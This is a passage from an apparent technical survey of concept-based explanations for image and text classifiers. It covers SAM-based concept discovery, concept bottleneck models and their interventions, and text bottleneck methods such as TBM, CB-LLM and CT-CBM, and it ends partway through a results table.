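SAM can outline an object, but it cannot separate the object's properties. The segment for a zebra contains its stripes, colours and body shape, so EAC hides them all at once. A user who learns that the segment was important still doesn't know whether the classifier relied on the stripes or the legs. Critics of saliency maps describe the same problem with highlighted regions.

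Clustering segments or searching for them by phrase only partly helps to separate a texture from the object it covers. HU-MCD may put striped segments from several photographs into one cluster, but if they all show the flanks of zebras, the concept could be "stripes" or "flank". ConEx can search for "striped fur", but GroundedSAM returns everything in the region where the fur is, so the phrase may be more specific than the evidence supports. CRAFT and ICE can describe one piece of a photograph as a mixture of several concepts, so in principle they are better suited to textures.

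HU-MCD can also miss small details because it drops segments that cover less than 1% of the photograph, which could exclude the eye of a distant bird. A classifier that depends on the eye would then seem to depend on the head, or some of its logit would end up in the leftover part.

SAM may be less reliable on unfamiliar types of image. Sun and colleagues report potentially worse results from a preliminary study of some other visual domains, and they warn that badly identified segments would also worsen EAC's explanations. They suggest versions of SAM adapted to fields such as medical and satellite imaging. Grobrügge and colleagues tested only ordinary photographs from ten easily distinguished classes and call for tests on finer distinctions.

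Another limit of ConEx is that it can draw maps only for convolutional networks, where each position in the grid of activations corresponds roughly to a place in the photograph. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information from all of them in every layer, so in later layers the activations of one patch also reflect the rest of the photograph. A beak may also be smaller than a patch or spread over several, which makes it even harder to locate.

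For vision transformers, ConEx therefore offers only global explanations. To build a CAV, it runs the whole photograph through the network and, halfway through the layers, averages the representations of the patches that overlap a segment. Removing the other patches would disrupt the network, but keeping them may let some of the segment's surroundings into the CAV. The average similarity between CAVs and new segments was just over 0.5 for the two transformers in the study and nearly 0.7 for the three convolutional networks.

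### Text prompts and SAM 3

The original SAM outlines one object for each point or box. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name that accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match in the photograph. Users can also draw a box around one example to find similar objects in the same picture. SAM 3 does the work of both networks in GroundedSAM and takes about 30 milliseconds per photograph on a powerful graphics processor.

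SAM 3 first estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the photograph and then looks for the location. In a method like ConEx, a segmentation model that outlines a beak in photographs without one would inflate the occurrence rate and put the wrong segments into the CAV. Carion and colleagues used a single score that combines the accuracy of the outlines with the accuracy of the decision about presence. On their own benchmark, people scored 72.8 and SAM 3 scored 54.1. A version of Grounding DINO combined with the original SAM, much like the system in ConEx, scored 3.3.

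The gap probably overstates the difference most users would notice, because Carion and colleagues built the benchmark with many deliberately misleading phrases and SAM 3 had trained on similar data. On LVIS, an older collection of labelled objects, the gap was smaller, with scores of 37.2 and 14.7. Even this gap suggests that replacing GroundedSAM with SAM 3 could give ConEx cleaner segments and let it test far more attributes.

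With SAM 3, the attributes would still have to work as prompts. Carion and colleagues designed it for simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, and they acknowledge that it struggles with aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images. A phrase such as "golden or cream coat", from ConEx's list for golden retrievers, may be too complicated.

Concepts without clear object boundaries are also difficult to segment. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that part of the network often responds to concepts such as shadows, transparent objects and camouflaged animals, but that SAM 3 can still produce no outlines because it estimates that the concept is unlikely to be present. Their extension, UNVEIL, adds a separately trained copy of the responsive part and a new test of whether the concept is present. It produces maps for such concepts and leaves SAM 3's own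 output unchanged. These maps could give explanation methods a wider range of concepts, although a map of a shadow still wouldn't separate a texture from the surface it is on.

Researchers have begun to use SAM 3 in work on explanations, but none of three examples from 2026 aims to discover concepts in an image classifier. *SAM-Sode* (2026) explains a network that detects bacteria. The method prompts SAM 3 with the points that an attribution method marks as important, and SAM 3 turns these scattered points into complete masks. This makes a saliency map easier to read but does not add concepts that recur across images.

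*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), by the ConEx team, uses SAM 3 to train classifiers that learn new classes in stages. Such classifiers may come to rely on backgrounds as they learn. A language model lists attributes, SAM 3 outlines them, and training rewards the classifier for relying on the outlined regions. Skipping the filters for occurrence and coverage lowered accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.9% on one benchmark. The filters may therefore matter little for training, but a poor concept in an explanation directly misleads the reader.

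*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) comes closest to concept discovery, but for a network that generates images. Given the name of an object, SAM 3 outlines the object in generated pictures. A linear classifier then learns to distinguish the network's activations inside the outlines from those outside, using units of a sparse autoencoder. Baker searches for the smallest set of units, up to 64, that keeps 95% of the accuracy the classifier reaches with all of them. To test whether the network uses these units, they are strengthened, which should add the object to a picture, or suppressed, which should remove it.

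## Models built to predict through concepts

All the methods so far explain classifiers that learned without concept labels, so they may find a concept that the classifier doesn't use to make predictions. For example, a bird classifier's activations might reveal wing colour even if the classifier tells species apart by their beaks. TCAV and deletion tests are meant to detect such cases, but both can mislead.

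A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores the concepts in a photograph and predicts the label from those scores alone, so nothing in the photograph can affect the prediction without changing a score. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. It also found that a CBM recognises concepts more accurately than linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations, as in TCAV. In a test on birds, the CBM got 3% of the attributes wrong and the linear classifiers got 9% wrong. Even an accurate linear classifier would not show how to change one concept in the activations without affecting others.

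### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A CBM consists of two functions. The first, $g$, turns a photograph $x$ into a list of concept scores, and the second, $f$, turns the scores into a predicted label:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Training requires images with labels for both the concepts and the class. Koh and colleagues used two such datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other has about 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten features such as bone spurs and a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. They compared three training schemes:

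- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces, including its mistakes.
- Joint: $f$ and $g$ learn together.

Joint training minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

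$L_Y$ measures the error in predicting the label, and $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in predicting concept $j$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, training largely ignores the concept labels and produces something close to an ordinary network.

The table shows the errors on new images. The X-ray error is the root mean square error, which is measured in grades and penalises large mistakes more heavily.

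| Training | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. On birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, but the other two schemes were more than 6 points below it. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network, although each X-ray came with ten extra labels.

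### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who notices a wrong concept score can correct it, and the model then recalculates its prediction. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose a model gives a sparrow 0.1 for "striped chest" and 0.4 for "white throat", and calculates the logit for "Savannah sparrow" as three times the first score minus the second, which is −0.1. If a birdwatcher who can see the stripes changes 0.1 to 1, the logit rises to 2.6.

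Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray features lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

The bird result is probably too optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed experts make no mistakes, and gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. The corrections therefore described a typical bird of the correct species, which made the species easier to identify.

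The training scheme also affects how well interventions work. The independent model was the most accurate when all ten X-ray features were corrected, because its second half had learned from true concepts. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected. Its concept scores did not match their labels well, which can happen when the scores also carry other information about the class, a problem known as leakage.

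In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated interventions on a much larger scale. They raised the scores of concepts labelled as present in each image, which increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. When they shuffled the concept labels, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the gains depended on raising the right concepts. But the labels came from an object detector, which searched training images only for concepts listed for the correct class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images in the same way, the interventions partly revealed the correct class to the model.

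### Interventions by real users

Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). Participants either told two species of sparrow apart or decided whether emails were fraudulent. Each model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items each participant saw.

On sparrows, people were right 73% of the time without help and 79% with the model's answer. Accuracy was 82% when they also saw the concepts and 83% when they could change them. For emails, the figures were 76%, 81%, 83% and 83%, in the same order. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help in either task. Seeing the concepts did help people reject the model's wrong answers about emails. They were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's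 answer.

About a third of the people who could change concept scores never did so. On sparrows, those who did were right 86% of the time, only just significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They may have been more motivated, although leaving out the inactive participants made no difference on emails. People changed wrong scores more often than correct ones, altering 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the correct ones on sparrows. On emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are open to interpretation, they altered 22% and 9%, and changing scores did not improve accuracy.

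People may also change concepts to learn how a model works. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople working with accurate models mostly changed concepts for reasons other than correcting errors. Laypeople and experts both made fewer changes over time, perhaps because they had come to understand the model or because the novelty had worn off.

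### Reusing a trained network

Labelling every training image for dozens of concepts is expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by reusing a trained network and a set of CAVs. The images used to compute the CAVs can come from a different dataset, and 50 pairs of images per concept are enough. The concept score for CAV $v_i$ is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{a(x) \cdot v_i}{|v_i|^2},$$

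where $a(x)$ stands for the network's activations just before its last layer. A new last layer then learns to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. Despite the name, a post-hoc bottleneck is a new classifier, so its concepts explain its own predictions and not those of the original network.

If the network is CLIP, which places text and images in the same space, its vector for the word "stripes" can replace a CAV, so users don't need example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took lists of concepts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge that records, for example, that cats have whiskers.

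On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the original model was 70.1% accurate. The bottleneck was 52.0% accurate with 170 concepts learned from example images and 60.0% accurate with 527 concepts from text. With eight medical concepts, the bottleneck nearly matched the original model on one skin lesion dataset. On a second, it had a 0.74 chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one, compared with 0.82 for the original model. That gap is larger than the paper's claim of matching performance suggests.

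A hybrid version adds a second prediction, made directly from the activations, to make up for missing concepts. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 69.1% with the text concepts, but the concept scores no longer explain the whole prediction.

Users can also edit the weights of the last layer, which changes the model's behaviour on every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on misleading data in which, for example, every picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that seemed wrong. This took about 34 seconds per model and raised accuracy for that class from 62.0% to 71.9% on new pictures without the misleading association. Deleting concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%, while retraining on pictures without the association raised it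 to 82.4%.

### Concept lists from a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts as well. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. The second question can produce background concepts, which ConEx tends to miss. Five filters then remove a concept if it fails any of these checks:

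- Length: it has more than 30 characters, like "white spots on the fur (in some cases)".
- Similarity to a class: its text similarity to any class name is above 0.85. Without this filter, an explanation might say that a picture shows a cat because it shows a cat.
- Duplication: its text similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9.
- Presence: its five highest CLIP scores on the training images have an average below a cut-off chosen for the dataset.
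- Learnability: after training, the similarity between the model's scores for the concept and CLIP's scores is below 0.45.

The filters make the list shorter and easier to read. For ImageNet, they reduced it from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. Removing any single filter had almost no effect on accuracy, except for the duplication filter. Without that one, the model was less accurate and its last layer could not be made as simple. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses two of the three questions, now with GPT-4, and applies similar filters for length, class names and presence.

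No person labels the images for concepts. Instead, a linear layer learns to turn the network's activations into scores that follow CLIP's. For each concept, training maximises

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{\bar{q}^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}^{\,3}}{|\bar{q}^{\,3}|\,|\bar{p}^{\,3}|},$$

where $q$ lists the layer's scores for all the training images and $p$ lists CLIP's. The bars mean that each list has been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing each number gives more weight to images where the concept is clearest, because a score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. The learnability filter uses the same measure, so it cannot detect a concept that CLIP itself gets wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that use human labels for fields such as medicine, where CLIP may be less reliable.

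The last layer keeps only 25 to 35 weights per class, so users can read each class as a short list of concepts. In one example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet because it gave the picture a high score for "a hat". Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction.

A label-free CBM has a weakness that comes from its design. Both of its steps are linear, and two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

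$$W_F\,(W_C\,a) = (W_F W_C)\,a.$$

With enough concepts, the last layer can recover the information needed for a prediction from the activations, whatever the concepts are called, so predicting through concepts does not guarantee that their meaning matters. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and a linear CBM still reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. When they added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

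### Scoring concepts on each segment

The bottlenecks above give each concept one score for the whole photograph, so a user can't see where the evidence came from. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, address this with SEG-MIL-CBM. For each photograph, CLIP selects likely concepts from a label-free list, and Grounding DINO and SAM outline them as segments, as in ConEx. The model then calculates a full set of concept scores, $z_i$, for each segment $i$ and combines them into the logit for class $y$:

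$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,(w_y \cdot z_i + b_y).$$

The weights $w_y$ set how much each concept counts toward the class, and $b_y$ is a constant. The attention weights $\alpha_{i,y}$, which add up to 1, set how much each segment counts. Some versions also adjust for the size of the segments.

Suppose a photograph has two segments, a bird with an attention weight of 0.8 and water with a weight of 0.2. If their scores for "gull" are 3 and −1, they contribute 2.4 and −0.2, giving a logit of 2.2. If "hooked beak" supplies 2 of the bird's 3 points, it accounts for 1.6 of the logit. The explanation uses the same numbers as the prediction but omits the constant.

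Separating objects from their surroundings should make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues had already found that a bottleneck can reduce this dependence. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, compared with 48–50% for the CBMs.

Eisenberg and colleagues used two similar tests. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. In Pawrious, a collection of generated dog pictures, 90% of the companion dogs in the training set appear on snow and 90% of the working dogs in a jungle. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of class and background. GroupDRO is a training method that uses background labels to improve accuracy on the worst combination.

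| Model | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst | Pawrious: average | Pawrious: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.3% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 75.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 19.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% | 97.7% | 87.4% |
| GroupDRO | 96.0% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 86.7% |

SEG-MIL-CBM did better than the other bottlenecks on both datasets, but on Waterbirds its average accuracy was far below the ordinary network's. The two bottlenecks without segments had lower accuracy than the ordinary network even in the worst case, so a bottleneck alone does not protect against misleading backgrounds.

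The concepts contributed little to the improvement. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the part of training that ties the scores to CLIP's concepts, worst-case accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed (72.0% against 71.3%). Accuracy fell to 68.7% when they used the whole photograph as one segment, and to 66.5% when they gave all segments equal attention. The benefit seems to come from selecting the right regions.

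A test of the explanations on bird photographs gave a similar result. SEG-MIL-CBM kept 90.5% of its predictions when given only the segment it ranked highest, compared with 68.2% when given a random segment. Ranking segments by attention alone, without the concepts, worked equally well.

### The cost in accuracy

Most recent papers still report a loss of accuracy, but its size varies widely. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained directly on a network's activations. Shi and colleagues' model, MM-CBM, compares the concepts in an image with those suggested by a class name. In CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues train the bottleneck to imitate the unrestricted classifier.

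| Model | Task | With bottleneck | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEG-MIL-CBM | ImageNet | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| MM-CBM | ImageNet | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 200 bird species | 77.4% | 81.0% |
| MM-CBM | 200 bird species | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| CBM-Suite | 100 ImageNet classes | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| CBM-Suite | 365 kinds of scene | 35.4% | 47.3% |

MM-CBM lost 3.9 points on average across seven datasets. When Shi and colleagues tested it without training it on the target dataset, the average loss rose to 9.8 points, and the loss on birds was 26 points. They suggest that the model's general list of 15,000 concepts may lack the details that distinguish bird species.

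A stronger underlying network can nearly close the accuracy gap. The CBM-Suite results in the table use a ResNet-50. The best network that Tapli and colleagues tested reached 96.1% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes with the bottleneck and 96.6% without it.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how strictly the model limits its concepts. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), continuous scores improve accuracy but allow more leakage, while independent training on yes-or-no concepts reduces leakage but lowers accuracy significantly. Using fewer concepts makes explanations easier to read but can also lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues compared models limited to about five concepts per prediction, the label-free CBM reached 52.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 31.4% on birds, while MM-CBM reached 70.5% and 58.8%. When Eisenberg and colleagues tried to reduce their bird classifier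 to about five concepts for all 200 species, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

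## Concept bottlenecks for text classification

A bottleneck for photographs can outline a segment to show where it found a concept. Text has no equivalent segments, and words or phrases taken alone often lose their meaning. For example, "complaints" suggests criticism, but "zero complaints" is praise. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) shows a sentiment detector that stays neutral after "zero" and turns strongly positive at "zero complaints".

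Treating every phrase as a concept also produces far too many concepts. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) criticise an earlier system for having hundreds of thousands of concepts, including phrases such as "for days" and "the lack of".

Tone is harder still, because it may not depend on particular words; a sarcastic comment can consist entirely of polite ones. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses adjectives that describe a whole comment. Social scientists chose the adjectives, a language model estimates how well each one fits, and a small classifier uses these estimates to recognise hate speech and replies that oppose it. This method beat the best recently published results on four of five datasets. Combining the adjectives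 with the activations of a standard text network raised performance by a further 1.8% on average, which suggests that the two carry partly different information.

Labelling concepts by hand is slow because a person may have to read an entire text to label one concept (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*). A yes-or-no label is also not enough, because a restaurant review can praise the food, criticise it or not mention it.

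Text does have one advantage over photographs. People describe concepts in words, so a language model can compare a description directly with the text.

### Text Bottleneck Models

In Ludan and colleagues' Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs), the language model GPT-4 both generates the concepts and scores every text for them. Users supply labeled texts and a description of the task, but no concepts.

A TBM starts with an empty list and adds concepts one at a time. Suppose it already has "food quality" and "atmosphere". On each concept, a review gets +1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 otherwise. Ludan and colleagues describe two reviews that both praise the food and the atmosphere. One complains about the limited menu and gives three stars, while the other praises the selection and gives five. Both reviews score (+1, +1), so no calculation based on these two concepts can tell them apart.

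The algorithm searches the training texts for cases like this, where concept scores are similar but prediction errors are large. It shows GPT-4 these texts and the existing list of concepts, and asks for a new concept that would separate the texts. "Menu variety" separates the two reviews.

For each concept, GPT-4 writes a description, a question, the permitted answers, guidance on choosing between them and a number for each answer. For "menu variety", the question is "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?" A second prompt fixes unclear questions. GPT-4 then answers the question for each text and quotes a passage as evidence. In one example, it answered "wide variety" and quoted "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed". Readers can use the quotation to judge the answer, but it does not prove that GPT-4 relied on that passage.

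A linear layer combines the answers into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for concept $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If the constant is 3 and the weights for food and atmosphere are both 0.5, the model predicts four stars for both reviews. Adding "menu variety" with a weight of 1 changes the predictions to 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5, which are correct. The weights provide a global explanation of the model, while the scores and quotations provide a local explanation of each prediction.

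The algorithm keeps the new concept only if it improves the predictions by a set margin on a random sample of 100 training texts. It makes 30 attempts to add a concept, so a TBM has at most 30. A list of this length is short enough to read, but the scores lose some detail. In Ludan and colleagues' example concept for product reviews, a text that both praises and criticises the build quality gets a 0, the same as one that never mentions it.

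### How accurate TBMs are

Ludan and colleagues tested TBMs on 12 datasets. Six concern sentiment, three with classes such as positive or negative and three with numbers such as star ratings. The other six cover news topics, patents, the purpose of scientific citations, fake news, partisan news, and whether one sentence follows from another. To limit the cost of GPT-4, the researchers mostly trained on 250 texts per dataset and tested on another 250.

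The table shows averages over each group of datasets. BERT and DeBERTa are pretrained text networks that Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, on each task. Naive Bayes is a simple method based on word frequencies. Lower squared error is better.

| Model | Sentiment classes: accuracy | Sentiment numbers: squared error | Other tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |
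| BERT | 79.1% | 1.123 | 67.1% |
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with up to 10 examples | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |
| TBM | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |

On sentiment, TBMs came close to the best model without a bottleneck. Their lead over GPT-4 in the first column comes almost entirely from a dataset of poems, where they reached 80.0% and GPT-4 reached 62.8%. On film and product reviews, the two were within one percentage point, or two or three test texts, of each other. The comparison with BERT and DeBERTa also favors TBMs more than it appears to, because 250 texts are very few for fine-tuning a network.

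TBMs did worst on patents and fake news, where they were 14 and 19.5 points behind the best model. Ludan and colleagues suspect that these tasks do not break down into independent concepts. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, but a linear layer weights the scores for the claim and its date separately and then adds them. Reviews suit this design better, because an opinion about the food rarely changes the meaning of an opinion about the service.

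### Checking the concepts by hand

Three of the researchers judged the concepts for six datasets and settled disagreements by majority vote. On average, they marked 25% of the concepts as redundant (repeating an earlier concept), 15% as leaky, 9% as harder to judge than the original task, 6% as subjective and 1% as irrelevant. The poem concepts had high rates of every problem except irrelevance.

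A concept is leaky in this sense if measuring it already amounts to doing the task. If a model predicts star ratings from a concept such as "overall satisfaction", we learn little more from the explanation than that satisfied customers give high ratings. "Customer recommendation", one of the most important concepts for restaurant reviews, comes fairly close to this. The algorithm's accuracy check does not guard against such concepts and may even favour them, because a concept that restates the label is bound to improve the predictions.

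To check the scores, Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same questions as GPT-4. For the median concept, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the workers 89% of the time on restaurant reviews, but only 55% on fake news. Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to concepts that are hard to measure, such as "fact checking", for which GPT-4 labeled a text as fact-checkable without having access to outside sources. The low agreement on fake news may partly explain why TBMs were so far behind the best model there. It also makes their explanations less trustworthy than on restaurant reviews.

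### The cost of asking GPT-4

A TBM needs GPT-4 for every prediction, to answer up to 30 questions about each new text. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is expensive and does not scale. It leaves TBM out of its experiments and argues that TBM is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because GPT-4, rather than a layer in the classifier, detects the concepts.

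The objection about cost is fair, and Ludan and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's answers. The objection about the name is weaker, because the final prediction still depends only on the concept scores. A more important difference is that a TBM can't explain an existing classifier. GPT-4's reasons for each answer also remain hidden.

Sun and colleagues calculated that labelling 560,000 texts for 476 concepts would take more than 266 million questions to a language model. Even with 30 concepts, it would take 16.8 million. Later methods therefore train a smaller network to score the concepts and use a language model only while building the classifier, if at all.

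### C3M: adding to a human list

Tan and colleagues start from concepts that people have chosen and labelled. For film reviews, these are acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. In their method, C3M, ChatGPT proposes further concepts, such as "soundtrack", and labels the reviews that people have not. It receives three human-labelled examples and must answer "positive", "negative" or "unknown".

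These automatic labels contain errors, so C3M does not train on them directly. It blends pairs of training texts, combining their activations, concept labels and final labels in the same proportion. For the concept labels $c_i$ and $c_j$ of two texts, the blended label is

$$\hat{c} = \lambda c_i + (1-\lambda)c_j, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.5.$$

Suppose a review is labelled 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it criticises it. Blending a positive review with a negative one, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.8 on the positive review, gives a label of 0.8. Training on such blended examples makes the network less sensitive to a single wrong label.

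With the pretrained network RoBERTa, C3M predicted restaurant ratings with 72.9% accuracy, against 73.1% for the same network without a bottleneck. Without blending, the bottleneck reached 69.9%, so learning directly from ChatGPT's labels lowered accuracy. On film reviews, C3M reached 99.7% and the network without a bottleneck 99.1%. C3M also tolerated some mistakes by users, as accuracy fell only slightly when Tan and colleagues deliberately gave two concepts wrong values.

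C3M still depends on a human list and human labels, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss important concepts.

### CB-LLM: scores from sentence embeddings

Sun and colleagues avoid both human labels and long series of questions. To build a CB-LLM classifier, they ask ChatGPT once per class for a list of relevant concepts. This gave 208 concepts for film reviews, 248 for Yelp reviews, 216 for the news collection AG News and 476 for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries.

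A sentence embedding model then turns every concept and every text into a list of numbers, so that those with similar meanings are close together. The score for a concept is the dot product of its embedding $E(c)$ and that of the text:

$$s_c(x) = E(c) \cdot E(x).$$

Scoring the largest dataset with embeddings took about 1.6 hours, while labeling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours. But embeddings measure how similar a text is to a concept, not whether the concept is present. For example, a review that calls a restaurant "anything but overpriced" may have an embedding close to that of "overpriced".

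CB-LLM corrects the scores before training on them. Each concept belongs to the class ChatGPT listed it under, and the correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept's class differs from the text's. A layer on top of a pretrained network learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from the reproduced scores. Classifying a new text requires neither ChatGPT nor the correction.

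| Dataset | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | RoBERTa without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the correction fixes wrong concept scores. A less favourable explanation is that the correction uses the true class, so the concepts with positive scores now reveal that class. Suppose a sports article discusses a football club's share price and "stock prices" is on the list of business concepts. The correction sets the article's score for "stock prices" to zero, although the article is about stock prices. The layer then learns which class a text belongs to as well as which concepts it contains. We would expect higher accuracy under either explanation.

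Human ratings offer some support for CB-LLM's concepts. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how well each concept matched the texts that scored highest on it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a system that combined ideas from TBM and C3M. However, for the rival system, Sun and colleagues labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset, using a smaller language model than the original methods did. The ratings also cover only the corrected version of CB-LLM, so they do not show whether the correction made its concepts clearer.

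In another test, Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model because people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews called something overpriced. The concept therefore mostly matches its name, but about a fifth of the changes affected reviews with no clear complaint about price.

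### CT-CBM: when to stop adding concepts

A list of several hundred concepts is too long to read, so Bhan and colleagues designed CT-CBM to find a small set that is still sufficient for the task. CT-CBM starts with an already fine-tuned classifier.

To find candidate concepts, CT-CBM first uses Gemma-2-9B, a small language model with nine billion parameters, to label the topics in each text. The model processes each text once instead of once per concept. CT-CBM then clusters topics with similar meanings, and each cluster becomes a candidate. For film synopses, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" end up in the same cluster, which Gemma labels "supernatural entities".

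CT-CBM ranks the candidates by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{importance}(c) \times \text{detectability}(c).$$

Importance and detectability both rely on a difference-of-means CAV, computed from texts with and without the concept. To measure importance, CT-CBM uses integrated gradients, as Visual-TCAV does, and calculates how strongly the activations' contributions to the correct class align with the CAV. To measure detectability, it predicts that a text contains the concept if its activations lie further along the CAV than those of the median text. It then compares these predictions with the labels using the F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every text with the concept and no others. A concept with an importance of 0.8 and a detectability of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so it ranks below one with 0.6 and 0.9, which scores 0.54.

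This rule penalizes rare concepts because a median threshold always marks half of the texts. If only 5% of the texts contain the concept, at least nine out of ten marked texts are false positives. The F1 score then cannot exceed about 0.18, even if the CAV ranks all the texts perfectly. A rare but decisive concept, such as a particular side effect in medical abstracts, could therefore score too low to enter the bottleneck.

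CT-CBM starts with enough concepts that at least 99% of the training texts contain one. It picks these from different groups of concepts that often occur together, to avoid near-duplicates. It then adds more concepts in rounds.

After each round, CT-CBM compares two versions of the model. One predicts the class from the concepts alone, while the other also has a side channel that takes unexplained information directly from the activations. If the side channel barely helps, the concepts should contain most of what the task needs. CT-CBM stops when

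$$A_{\text{concepts}} \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{concepts + side channel}},$$

where $A$ stands for performance and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. It then deletes the side channel. Bhan and colleagues call the resulting set of concepts complete, but the rule leaves some room. If the version with the side channel is 92% accurate, the concepts need to reach only 87.4%.

CT-CBM usually came much closer to the original classifier. The table gives Bhan and colleagues' results with BERT. In this comparison, all three methods used concepts from the C3M procedure, and Gemma did the labelling.

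| Dataset | BERT alone | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts in C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts in CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
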